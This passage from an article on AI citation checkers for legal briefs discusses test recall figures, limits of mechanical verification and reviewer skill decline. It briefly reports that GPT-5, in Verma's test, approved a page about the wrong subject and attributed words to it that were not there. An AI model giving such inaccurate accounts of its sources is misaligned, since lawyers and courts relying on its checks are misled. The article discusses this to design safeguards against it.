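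The recall figures from the Princeton test may be too high, because the researchers planted most of the errors. A checker might easily find a deliberately altered sentence but overlook an error that a closely related model made while drafting. A firm that tests a checker on old briefs should therefore include some that its own drafting model wrote.

A model can also be misled by what it reads. In Verma's test, GPT-5 approved a page about the wrong subject and attributed words to it that were not there. If the checker sees the whole brief, a confident argument might encourage a similar mistake, so the precaution for human reviewers also makes sense here. The firm can also require the checker to copy out the sentence that supports the claim and have ordinary software confirm that the sentence is in the decision, which would have caught the words GPT-5 invented.

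### Judgements with no mechanical test

Lawyers also have to decide things that no lookup or text search can settle. A real, correctly quoted decision may have been overruled, and Liu and colleagues note that the free database CourtListener does not show whether a decision is still good law. A program that checks the citations in a brief also cannot detect a decisive case that the brief leaves out. Whether an argument is worth making depends on the client, the judge and what the other side is likely to say.

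As software removes the invented cases and false quotations, these questions will make up a larger share of what people have to check. They also need the most experience. Gan and Gan's model predicts that an organisation with a very good checker may let that experience decline, so a firm could run short of capable readers just when the remaining errors require them.

Tools can still reduce the reader's work. A firm could require every citation in a draft to come with the exact sentence it relies on. Software would confirm that the sentence appears in the decision, and the lawyer would compare it with the claim in the draft instead of searching a long opinion for support. This is faster, and it makes the lawyer less likely to be swayed by a persuasive brief. But the sentence might come from a dissent, or from a passage describing an argument the court rejected, so the lawyer would still have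 to read the surrounding pages in the few decisions that could settle the case.
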